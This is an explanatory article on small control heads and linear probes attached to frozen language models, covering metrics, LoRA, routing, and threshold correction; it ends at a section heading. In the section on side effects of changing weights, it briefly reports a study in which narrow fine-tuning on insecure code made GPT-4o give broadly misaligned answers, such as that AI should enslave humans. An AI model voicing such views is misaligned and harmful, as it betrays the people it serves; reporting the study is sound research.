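# Small control heads on frozen language models: what can be improved without changing the weights

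## What it means to adapt a model without changing its weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and developers usually change that behaviour by training the weights further. They can also leave the weights unchanged and attach a small trained module that reads the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. The unchanged model is called a frozen backbone, and the module is called a control head. The head outputs a score, which a program uses to choose an action, such as giving the answer, calling a tool, asking the user for a missing detail, abstaining, or handing the task to a stronger model. Most of the evidence on such heads dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone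 can download) with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

A head is worth building only if the model's activations contain information that its answer leaves out, and sometimes they do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In half the problems it did; in the other half, a single edit had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered YES every time. But a probe (a linear classifier) trained on the model's activations for problems with other logical structures scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones in about 96 per cent of pairs.

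### One question, from text to answer

Following one of these problems through the network shows how both results can hold. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens and, for the 0.6B model, 28 layers. Each token selects one row of a table called the embedding matrix, and that row (about a thousand numbers in a model this small) is the token's starting vector. Every layer updates the vector at every position. Attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Attention can't draw on later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole question, and the model starts its answer from there.

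The model multiplies the final hidden state at that position, h, by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-0.6B, this is the same matrix as the embedding matrix. The dot product of h with a row is that token's logit, or raw score, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program appends the token with the highest logit to the text and runs the network again for the next token.

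For a yes-or-no question two logits matter. If w_yes and w_no are the two output rows, the logit margin is

m = w_yes·h − w_no·h = (w_yes − w_no)·h = u·h

where u is the difference between the rows. With toy vectors h = (2, 1), w_yes = (3, 1) and w_no = (1, 2), the logits are 7 and 4, u is (2, −1), and m is 3. A program that allows only these two tokens outputs YES when m is above zero and NO when it is below. The model's answer therefore comes down to one direction, u, and one cut-off, zero. In the case of Qwen3-0.6B all 1,200 margins lay above zero, which explains the 1,200 YESes, but the margins of valid conclusions tended to lie higher.

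### Measuring a score

A score can rank cases well and still lead to bad decisions. AUROC (often written AUC) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose two valid conclusions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two invalid ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The score orders three of the four valid-invalid pairs correctly, so AUROC is 0.75, and adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. The margins of Qwen3-0.6B can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.89 even though the model's answers are useless.

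F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged), so calculating it requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, three of the same four cases are flagged, including both positives, which gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. A model that answers YES to everything would get an F1 of 0.67 on this set, so an F1 figure means little unless the reader also knows the share of positives.

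Calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If only 60 of those 100 predictions are right, the gap is 0.2. Adding another 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right, brings the error over all 200 to 0.1. A low error doesn't show that a score is useful. If half the cases in a set are positive, a head that outputs 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

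### Where one can intervene

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. Different wording or a few worked examples change the hidden states without any training. The decision threshold is the next easiest. One can move the cut-off on m away from zero, or fit the two numbers a and b in σ(az + b), where z is a logit and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues describe this second method, called Platt scaling, which keeps the network's weights fixed.

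The simplest control head reads the model's hidden state h and computes σ(w·h + c), which has the same form as the model's own margin. The model's direction u comes from training on text prediction, while w is fitted to the decision at hand using labelled examples. Heads can also be larger. Those in *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) read the whole sequence of hidden states behind a generated answer. Whatever its size, a head of this kind only reads hidden states, so it doesn't change what the backbone computes.

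Other modules, such as a steering vector or an adapter (a small extra layer), change the activations in mid-computation, so everything downstream can change although the stored weights do not. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weight matrices. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts three of these methods into one formula. A linear layer computes Wh + b. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both W and b, LoRA changes W through two thin matrices, and a steering vector changes only b. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, fine-tuning has about 16.8 million trainable numbers, LoRA at rank 8 has 65,536, and the vector has 4,096. A linear head on a hidden state of the same width changes neither W nor b and has 4,097 trainable numbers.

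LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common compromise. It keeps each pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA to it (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *LoRA*, 2021). If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the exact original model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new model for each task. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA at rank 4 cut the file per task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Storing a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 GB, including the shared original model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

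| Place | What training sets | What one stores | Way back to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually nothing | Text | Delete the text; exact |
| Decision threshold | One or two numbers | Those numbers | Drop them; exact |
| Control head that reads | A small classifier | The classifier, beside the backbone | Detach it; exact |
| Module that writes into activations | A vector or small layers | The same, beside the backbone | Switch it off; exact |
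| LoRA, kept separate | A and B | A and B | Detach them; exact |
| LoRA, merged | A and B | A full set of altered weights | Reload the original; subtraction may leave errors |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | A full new model | Reload the original, if someone kept it |

The two LoRA rows differ because of rounding. Hu and colleagues proposed storing W₀ + BA as a single matrix, which adds no running time, and recovering W₀ later by subtracting BA. This works in exact arithmetic, but real checkpoints store rounded numbers, and the rounding is coarser for larger numbers, so subtraction may not restore every weight to its old value. Rounding damages the adapter more than the original weights. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) reports merging a deliberately small update into a 120-billion-parameter model in the 16-bit format BF16. The median change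 to a weight was 1.5 per cent of one rounding step, and the merge erased 66 per cent of the update (by norm). In a release of the same model that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the loss was 93 per cent. Larger updates lose a smaller share.

Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights can change the model's outputs. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 LoRA checkpoints on 3,406 prompts. Three checkpoints met the criteria set in advance, which required the two versions to agree on at least 99 per cent of answers and differ by at most 0.02 on each headline rate. Keeping the adapter separate is better for anyone who wants to be able to go back to the original model or to run the model that training produced.

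### What a head can find in a hidden state

A method that only reads a model's hidden states cannot add to the information they contain about the answer. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t, where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the logic problems, the hidden state is computed from the question, the margin from the hidden state, and the answer from the margin, and each step can at best preserve the information it receives. A head may learn general regularities from its training labels, but its only information about a particular question comes from the hidden states.

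That limit is very loose. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth arithmetic, and coarse rounding can break it, but the paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models without a collision. It gives an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer. The hidden state therefore keeps all the information in the question, and it determines any verdict that follows from the question, but only in the sense that the raw text already did. Computing a uniquely determined answer can still take real work, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out about recovering prompts.

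What matters is how much a limited observer can get out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. One first fixes a family V of predictors that the observer may use. Let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves in predicting Y from X, and Hᵥ(Y) the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

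Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is close to what a linear probe measures. For a balanced set of valid and invalid conclusions, the uncertainty without any input is 1 bit. If the best linear predictor on h always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is 0.85 bits. If the model answers YES every time, an observer who sees only its answers has 0 bits of usable information.

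Computation can increase usable information, although the data processing inequality says it cannot increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext determines the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns something only after the message is decrypted. Transformer layers also make information more usable. Villuri and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B and found that AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 but reached about 0.95 by layer 16, even though the prompt already determined the verdict.

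A control head and the model's own output rows both read the same h, but the output is restricted to one direction and a cut-off at zero. The head can use whichever direction best separates the labelled examples, so it can recover a decision that the output discards, without contradicting any theorem. However, a head with enough capacity and labels could learn to do the deduction itself, and its success would then reveal little about what the backbone had computed.

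### Why leave the weights alone

The simplest reason to train a small head and leave the model's weights unchanged is that it takes little compute. For a model of about 9 billion parameters, Ghasemabadi and colleagues generated the data and trained two heads in under a day on one high-end GPU, and training the heads took no more than 16 GB of memory. This also makes it practical to equip a new backbone soon after its release, though the head needs new training because they train it on outputs and hidden states from the same backbone it will be used with.

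Changing a model's weights can also have side effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the share of misaligned answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, rose from 0 to 20 per cent. A more ordinary side effect is the loss of unrelated skills. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's thinking-mode score fell from 0.458 to 0.222 after full fine-tuning on mathematics by reinforcement learning, while LoRA runs stayed at the base model's level.

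Full fine-tuning does not always cause more forgetting than LoRA. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at a range of learning rates, using the optimizer that had pretrained each model. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and had learned at least as much. Careful tuning can therefore reduce forgetting, but a head that only reads from the backbone avoids it by construction, because the backbone's outputs stay the same on every task. The system as a whole can still get worse, because a head that abstains too readily will withhold answers the model would have got right.

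Freezing also means that no head can repair the computation inside the backbone. A head's value for each kind of decision therefore depends on which errors arise in that computation and which arise in reading out its result. Villuri and colleagues propose two measurements to find out. If the answers are at chance but the margin ranks the cases well, the fault lies in the cut-off, and changing one number may fix it. If the margin ranks badly but a probe ranks well, the hidden states contain a verdict that the output rows do not pick up, and a head could recover it. If the probe also fails, the hidden states contain no verdict that a linear reader can find. A head might still detect that the attempt is going wrong and pass the task to a stronger model, but the right answer has to come from somewhere else.

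## How a control head is built and trained

Multi-Head Latent Control (Ghasemabadi et al., July 2026) attaches two heads to one frozen backbone. The capability head estimates how good the backbone's answer is. The resolution head estimates whether the backbone should have asked the user for a missing detail, called a tool, or said that it could not help. Both heads run after the backbone has written at least the beginning of an answer.

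### From hidden states to an action

The backbone first answers the prompt in the ordinary way. Every generated token has a hidden state at every layer, and the program keeps the states from one layer. An answer of T tokens therefore gives a matrix with T rows, one per token. Since T differs from answer to answer, the program pools the matrix to a fixed number of rows. An encoder, which is a small neural network, condenses the pooled matrix into a single vector z, and an output layer f turns z into scores. The two heads read different layers, so each has its own z:

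c = σ(f_c(z_c))

(r_info, r_tool, r_cant) = σ(f_r(z_r))

The capability score c is one number between 0 and 1. The resolution head gives three such numbers, one for each kind of intervention, and none for answering directly. The three need not add up to 1, because σ acts on each separately.

Training adjusts the encoder and output layer of each head to reduce a loss. For the capability head this is a weighted squared error, where yᵢ is the quality label of answer i and wᵢ is the weight of that example:

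L_c = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the resolution head it is binary cross-entropy, where tₐ is 1 if action a is the proper one and 0 if it isn't. For one example:

L_r = −Σₐ [tₐ log rₐ + (1 − tₐ) log(1 − rₐ)]

The choice of loss affects what a score means. Unweighted squared error is lowest when c equals the average label of similar cases. Because the labels are graded, a score of 0.5 can mean that an answer is reliably half right or that it is entirely right half the time. Weighting the loss also shifts the scores, so if wrong answers counted double, the best score for an answer with an even chance of being right would be 1/3. A cut-off on c therefore needs tuning, and a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of success.

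A program can turn the scores into an action in two stages. If c is at least 0.8, it returns the backbone's answer. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest resolution score if that score is at least 0.5, and hands the task to a stronger model if not.

Suppose a user asks what 4,300 Norwegian kroner are worth in pounds today, and the system has a currency tool. The backbone generates an answer from an old exchange rate without using the tool. The capability head gives 0.31, and the resolution head gives 0.12 for asking, 0.84 for the tool and 0.07 for declining. Since 0.31 is below 0.8, the program doesn't release the answer, and since 0.84 is above 0.5, it calls the tool. If this were a training example with the tool as the correct action, the resolution loss would be −log 0.88 − log 0.84 − log 0.93, or about 0.37. If the highest of the three scores had been 0.4, the program would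 have sent the question to the stronger model.

The order of the stages matters only when the two heads' scores lead to different actions. If c is 0.85 and the tool score is 0.6, this policy returns the answer, while a policy that applied the resolution head first would call the tool. The published experiments don't show which order is better, because Ghasemabadi and colleagues evaluate the heads separately. They test the capability head on handing tasks to a larger model and on web search, and the resolution head on a benchmark of tool decisions.

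### Where the labels come from

For the capability head, the backbone answered prompts from a mixture of 120,000 examples from 15 sources, including competition mathematics, trivia, conversations that involve tools, and questions about charts, documents and app screens. The mixture is broad because a head trained on visual mathematics alone transferred poorly. A judge model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1. This score became the label, so each label describes how this particular backbone handled the prompt.

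The resolution labels come from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model can determine when to call a tool, when to ask a follow-up question, and when the available tools cannot meet a request. Its training data consist of preferences between responses rather than one correct action per request, so Ghasemabadi and colleagues had a judge model assign an action to each request. The backbone answered the same requests, and they trained the head to predict the assigned action from the backbone's hidden states, regardless of which action the backbone had chosen.

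Because the labels come from a judge, the head can learn to correct the backbone. If they recorded the backbone's own choices, the head would learn to repeat its mistakes. However, the resolution label for a given request is the same whichever model is the backbone. A head that predicts this label well may be drawing on a decision the backbone had reached internally, or it may have learned from the labels which requests need a tool. Any head trained on these labels also learns the judge's consistent errors.

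### Inside the encoder

The encoder comes from Gnosis, an earlier method that predicts whether a generated answer is correct (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025, *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*). Gnosis takes the final-layer hidden states of the prompt and the answer, reduces each to 192 numbers, and pools the sequence to 192 positions. In a text of 1,920 tokens, each position covers about ten tokens. The steps after pooling always work on 192 × 192 = 36,864 numbers, so by design their computation doesn't grow with the length of the text.

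Next, convolutions mix each position with its neighbours. Some of the filters skip positions, so they cover a longer stretch of text with the same number of weights. A gating step then strengthens the more informative features. Three layers of attention let every position draw on all the others, including later ones, which the backbone's attention does not allow. Finally, the encoder takes a few weighted averages of the 192 positions, each with weights set by a trained query vector. It joins these averages and projects them to the vector z.

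A simpler network might have done as well, so Ghasemabadi and Niu removed or replaced the parts one at a time:

| Hidden-state encoder | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 2.6 million | 0.92 |
| No convolution stage | 2.4 million | 0.89 |
| No attention between positions | 1.3 million | 0.85 |
| Plain average in the last step | 2.1 million | 0.89 |
| Average of all positions, then a small network | 0.7 million | 0.82 |
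| 384 features per position | 9.3 million | 0.92 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.82 is large enough to suggest that the order and position of the hidden states contain information about correctness that averaging removes. The smaller gaps are less certain. The mathematics test behind the 0.92 is small because its problems come from five competitions.

Unlike Multi-Head Latent Control, Gnosis reads the backbone's attention maps as well as its hidden states. These maps record how strongly each token drew on each earlier one. Gnosis shrinks each map it uses to a 256 × 256 grid and describes it with a small convolutional network and fixed statistics, such as how spread out the attention is. On mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states alone and the attention maps alone each reached an AUROC of 0.92, and the two together reached 0.95. On trivia questions, the hidden states alone matched the combination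 at 0.87. Leaving out the maps probably hurts performance little on short factual answers and somewhat more on long reasoning.

The full Gnosis head has about 5 million parameters. Ghasemabadi and Niu compared it with a probe that reads only the hidden state of the final answer token. Gnosis scored 0.95 against the probe's 0.86 on mathematics, 0.87 against 0.71 on trivia, and 0.80 against 0.69 on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test that was not in its training data. Gnosis also often beat much larger judges, but on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics answers it scored 0.85 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92. A head trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 also worked on a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, scoring 0.93 on mathematics against 0.96 for a head trained on the larger model itself.

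All these figures exclude questions on which the backbone gave no valid final answer. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, these made up 7 per cent of the mathematics cases for Qwen3-1.7B and 36 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of correctness prediction, because a missing answer is easy to detect without a head. Someone building a complete system still has to decide how to handle those cases, which will already have used the full token budget.

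Both methods take little compute to train. Gnosis labels its training examples automatically by comparing final answers with known solutions, and it uses binary cross-entropy as the loss because each answer is either right or wrong. Ghasemabadi and Niu generated the data and trained the head for gpt-oss-20B in about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs, for roughly $25. Multi-Head Latent Control trains in less than a day on one GPU. Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds to score an answer. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, a separate network trained to grade answers, took 930 milliseconds when answers were limited to 12,000 tokens and 2,465 milliseconds when the limit was 24,000 tokens.

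### Which layer, and how much of the answer

Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested three layers for each head: layer 5, a middle layer and the final one. For the capability head on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model in thinking mode, ranking performance barely differed, with an AUROC of 0.85 at layer 5, 0.87 at the middle layer and 0.86 at the final one. They chose the final layer because it did better on their other measures. Its expected calibration error was 0.14, compared with 0.16 at the middle layer and 0.21 at layer 5, and it identified wrong answers with higher precision. Calibration matters because the policy compares the score with a fixed cut-off.

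On the version of the model without thinking mode, the resolution head worked best at the middle layer, with 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.0 at the final layer and 64.2 at layer 5. A plausible reason is that the last layers prepare the next token, while the resolution label concerns the request more than the wording of the reply. The middle layer's advantage may be slightly inflated, because the paper's main results also give 70.1 as this model's accuracy, which suggests that the same examples were used to choose the layer and to calculate the headline figure.

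A head that needs the full answer can't save any of the time spent generating it. Ghasemabadi and colleagues therefore also trained and tested capability heads on the first 50, 200 and 1,000 generated tokens. AUROC was 0.66, 0.80 and 0.82, respectively, compared with 0.86 for the full answer. Most of the improvement came between 50 and 200 tokens, where calibration error also fell from 0.32 to 0.18. A head trained on full answers did worse on 200-token beginnings than one trained on such beginnings, so the training text has to match the text the head will be used on.

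Gnosis looks more flexible in this respect. It came close to its best accuracy after processing 40 per cent of an answer, although it was trained only on complete answers. But 40 per cent of a 12,000-token solution is 4,800 tokens, far more than 200. A program also can't calculate when an answer is 40 per cent complete, because the final length is unknown until the answer ends.

An early score can also look more predictive than it is if the model has already stated its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for this in models that run the same layers several times. Of 530 held-out responses, 412 stated no answer within the first 48 tokens. For those 412, a probe on the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, though this estimate is rough because only 45 of them were wrong. The hidden states added information beyond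 the visible text. In a variant of the test that labels each case by the model's first final answer, surface features reached an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance, and the hidden states reached 0.777. The interval for the difference ran from 0.105 to 0.407.

### Deciding before any text

The simplest control head is a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used one to predict whether a model needs a tool. They had the model answer 900 training tasks without tools and labelled each task 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. The head's input x joins the last prompt token's hidden states from all layers end to end. With 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per state, x would have 57,344 entries, far more than there are examples. The regression could then fit every training label by coincidence, so they added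 a penalty on large weights. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

The head adds less than 0.7 milliseconds to a request. Sun and colleagues put the time a model needs to read the prompt at 10 to 100 milliseconds, and the time for each generated token at 5 to 50. Those token speeds give a rough price for each point at which the capability head of Ghasemabadi and colleagues could decide:

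| Decision after | Time spent generating | AUROC of the capability head |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | None | Not tested |
| 50 tokens | 0.25 to 2.5 seconds | 0.66 |
| 200 tokens | 1 to 10 seconds | 0.80 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 to 50 seconds | 0.82 |
| The full answer | 1 to 10 minutes for 12,000 tokens | 0.86 |

A decision made at the prompt loses more accuracy the more the model does afterwards. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether gpt-oss-20B would solve mathematics problems. From the lowest to the highest of the model's three levels of reasoning effort, its success rate rose from 87 to 92 per cent, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A baseline using only weighted word counts fell from 0.68 to 0.58, so the probe's lead shrank as well. With longer reasoning,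 the outcome can depend more on steps the model has not yet taken, and a higher success rate leaves fewer failures to learn from. A small nonlinear network still reached 0.76 at the highest level but did slightly worse than the linear probe at the middle level, so it is unclear how much of the lost signal a better head would recover.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compares probes that run before generation with probes that run after it, on the same five models. On questions about a given passage, the best early probe had an AUROC about 4 per cent below that of the best late one on average. On questions that require combining several facts, the gap was between 6 and 7 per cent. The gap varied a great deal by model. For Qwen2.5-7B on the multi-fact questions, AUROC was 0.59 before generation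 and 0.73 after. For Qwen3.5-9B on a set of search-engine questions, the early probe did better, at 0.82 against 0.77. This probably reflects the probes or their training, since the finished answer should only add information.

Early heads also need different labels because they run before there is an answer to grade, and a model that samples its words may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers per training prompt and used the share of wrong ones as the target. If four of the ten are wrong, the target is 0.4, whereas a single answer would give 0 or 1. This raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B on the passage questions, but two of the five models gained nothing on the multi-fact questions. Labelling also takes about ten times as much work.

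A head at the end of the prompt may simply pick up the prompt's length, since longer tasks are often harder. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), length alone predicted above chance whether the model's first program would pass its tests on 444 programming tasks. The paper's check for this fits each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state to prompt length, subtracts the fitted part, and trains the probe on the remainder. Other builders could copy this check, though it removes only the linear effect of length.

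When a system hands some tasks to a stronger model, the average response takes longer the later the head decides. Suppose a small model takes 20 seconds to answer, a large one takes 30, and the head hands over 40 per cent of tasks. If the head waits for the small model's full answer, the average time is 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32 seconds. That is slower than sending everything to the large model, though it may still be cheaper. The system also can't show the user any text until the small model has finished. If the head decides after 2 seconds, the average falls to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 32 = 24.8 seconds. Deciding from the prompt alone brings it to 24 seconds, but saving another 0.8 seconds might not justify even a modest loss of accuracy.

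## Where a correct decision is lost between hidden state and answer

Not every wrong answer needs a control head, since some can be corrected by changing the decision threshold. Villuri and colleagues distinguish the two cases by comparing the AUROC of the logit margin with that of a probe on the same labelled cases. When a model's answers are no better than chance, a high margin AUROC suggests a misplaced threshold. A margin AUROC near 0.5 with a high probe AUROC suggests that the hidden state encodes the verdict but the output direction u doesn't capture it. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because no threshold can separate cases that the margin doesn't rank correctly. If both AUROCs are low, a linear head has nothing to recover.

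### A toy example

In a made-up example, two valid items have margins of 6.0 and 5.2, and two invalid items have margins of 4.1 and 3.5. All four margins are above zero, so the model outputs YES each time and gets two right. But both valid margins are higher than both invalid ones, so the margin AUROC is 1, and a cut-off of 4.6 would make every answer correct. The margins have a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 0.97, so the threshold offset, the distance from the centre of the margins to the point where the answer changes, is about 4.9 standard deviations.

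If both pairs had the same margins, 5.2 and 4.1, the margin AUROC would fall to 0.5 (a tie counts as half), and every cut-off would get exactly two of the four items right. Suppose the hidden state also contains a second number, to which u gives no weight. It is 0.9 and 0.7 for the valid items and −0.8 and −0.6 for the invalid ones. A probe that reads this number, with a cut-off at zero, gets all four right.

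Finally, if the valid and invalid items have the same two states, (5.2, 0.9) and (4.1, −0.6), no reader of any kind can separate them.

| Toy case | Valid items | Invalid items | Margin AUROC | Best linear probe AUROC | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | 6.0 and 5.2 | 4.1 and 3.5 | 1 | 1 | A cut-off of 4.6 |
| Missed direction | (5.2, 0.9) and (4.1, 0.7) | (5.2, −0.8) and (4.1, −0.6) | 0.5 | 1 | A head |
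| No decodable verdict | (5.2, 0.9) and (4.1, −0.6) | The same two states | 0.5 | 0.5 | More computation or another model |

In practice, two different prompts almost never give identical states, so a low probe score only shows that this kind of probe did not separate valid from invalid items. If the invalid items in the last row were (5.2, −0.6) and (4.1, 0.9), every linear score would still have an AUROC of 0.5, but a nonlinear head could learn that an item is valid when its two numbers are both high or both low.

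### The logic experiment

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all the logic problems described earlier, and most of the loss there comes from the threshold. The margins were centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules, and changing the order of the options in the prompt made no difference.

Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single number, the cut-off τ, on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The value stayed close to 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, did no better. Using the median margin as the cut-off also gave 81 per cent and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

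The model's output direction also loses some accuracy. A probe with an ordinary cut-off reached 89.8 per cent accuracy on the same trials, so one number closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe's. Valid and invalid cases were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the model's output direction and 2.28 along the probe's. In the 4-billion-parameter model of the same family, both distances were 3.74.

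| Logic problems | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

A head can add very little to the larger models. Their margins already fall on both sides of zero, and the probe's lead over the margin shrinks to about 0.01. A probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63 per cent) of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent against the model's 93.2, so it must also have got about 30 trials wrong that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would give a net gain of 22 correct answers in 1,200.

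These results come from synthetic English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues caution that the order they find (answers worst, then margin, then probe) may not hold on natural tasks with noisy labels. They also didn't shift the threshold inside the activations, so the probe results remain correlational. The probe partly detects the wording of the candidate conclusion rather than any deduction.

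### What moves the threshold

The prompt strongly affects where the margins fall. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, three pairs of meaningful answer words and two option orders, for 90 configurations in total. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, and was at chance beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, regardless of the model's ability. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a model with every margin on the same side of zero always gives the same answer. The more informative result is that the ranking was more stable than accuracy, with margin AUROC varying between two and eight times less within each model. Fitting one cut-off per configuration reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022.

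This also explains a good part of what worked examples do. Putting four of them in the prompt reduced Qwen3-0.6B's offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised its accuracy from 50 to 81.9 per cent. Margin AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples did reorder some cases, but a fitted cut-off achieves about the same accuracy without them.

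Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset toward YES comes from pretraining at small scale. Training from human preferences can reward agreement, but the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, from before that stage, already has an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The base 4B model has an offset of −0.2.

Threshold correction also works in other settings, though unevenly. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested it on 12 open-weight models, using questions with two, three or four answer options. They average the log-probability that the model gives each option over 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers of each correct answer, and subtract those averages from the scores on new questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 59.0 to 87.9 per cent on yes-or-no questions from bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6 per cent and gained only 2.1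 points. On MMLU, a broad academic test with four options, neither version changed by more than 0.7 points in any subject group, because both had little preference among the four letters to begin with.

The correction has to be fitted to the exact setting. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10 per cent of transfers between prompt formats succeeded, 10 per cent between models of one family, and 22 per cent between datasets. In the logic experiment, a cut-off fitted on one phrasing gave 77 to 83 per cent accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, and 63 to 75 per cent where the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. An established shortcut, estimating the bias from a meaningless placeholder instead of a real problem, gave only 55.9 per cent. Getting the benefit therefore probably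 requires a sample of real questions for each prompt.

### Reversed symbols and missing answers

Two of the failures in these experiments fall outside the scheme. One appeared when Villuri and colleagues asked models to reply with an arbitrary letter, for example B if the conclusion follows and A if it doesn't. With one of the two option orders, the 4B model's margin AUROC was 0.03. The margin ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one, so the verdict was present in the output but reversed. Moving the threshold can't repair this, and accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent after the correction. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.97, but knowing to reverse it would require labelled cases for that exact prompt. It is safer to replace the letters with YES and NO.

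The other failure explains why the 8B model does worse in free text than the 4B model in the table above. Of the 8B model's 1,200 free-text replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 93.7 per cent on the rest, and 94.3 per cent when the program allowed only the two answer tokens. A head could also recover these verdicts, but restricting the output does so without training. In an evaluation that records only whether the reply was right, this formatting fault looks the same as a reasoning failure.

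### When the output direction misses the verdict

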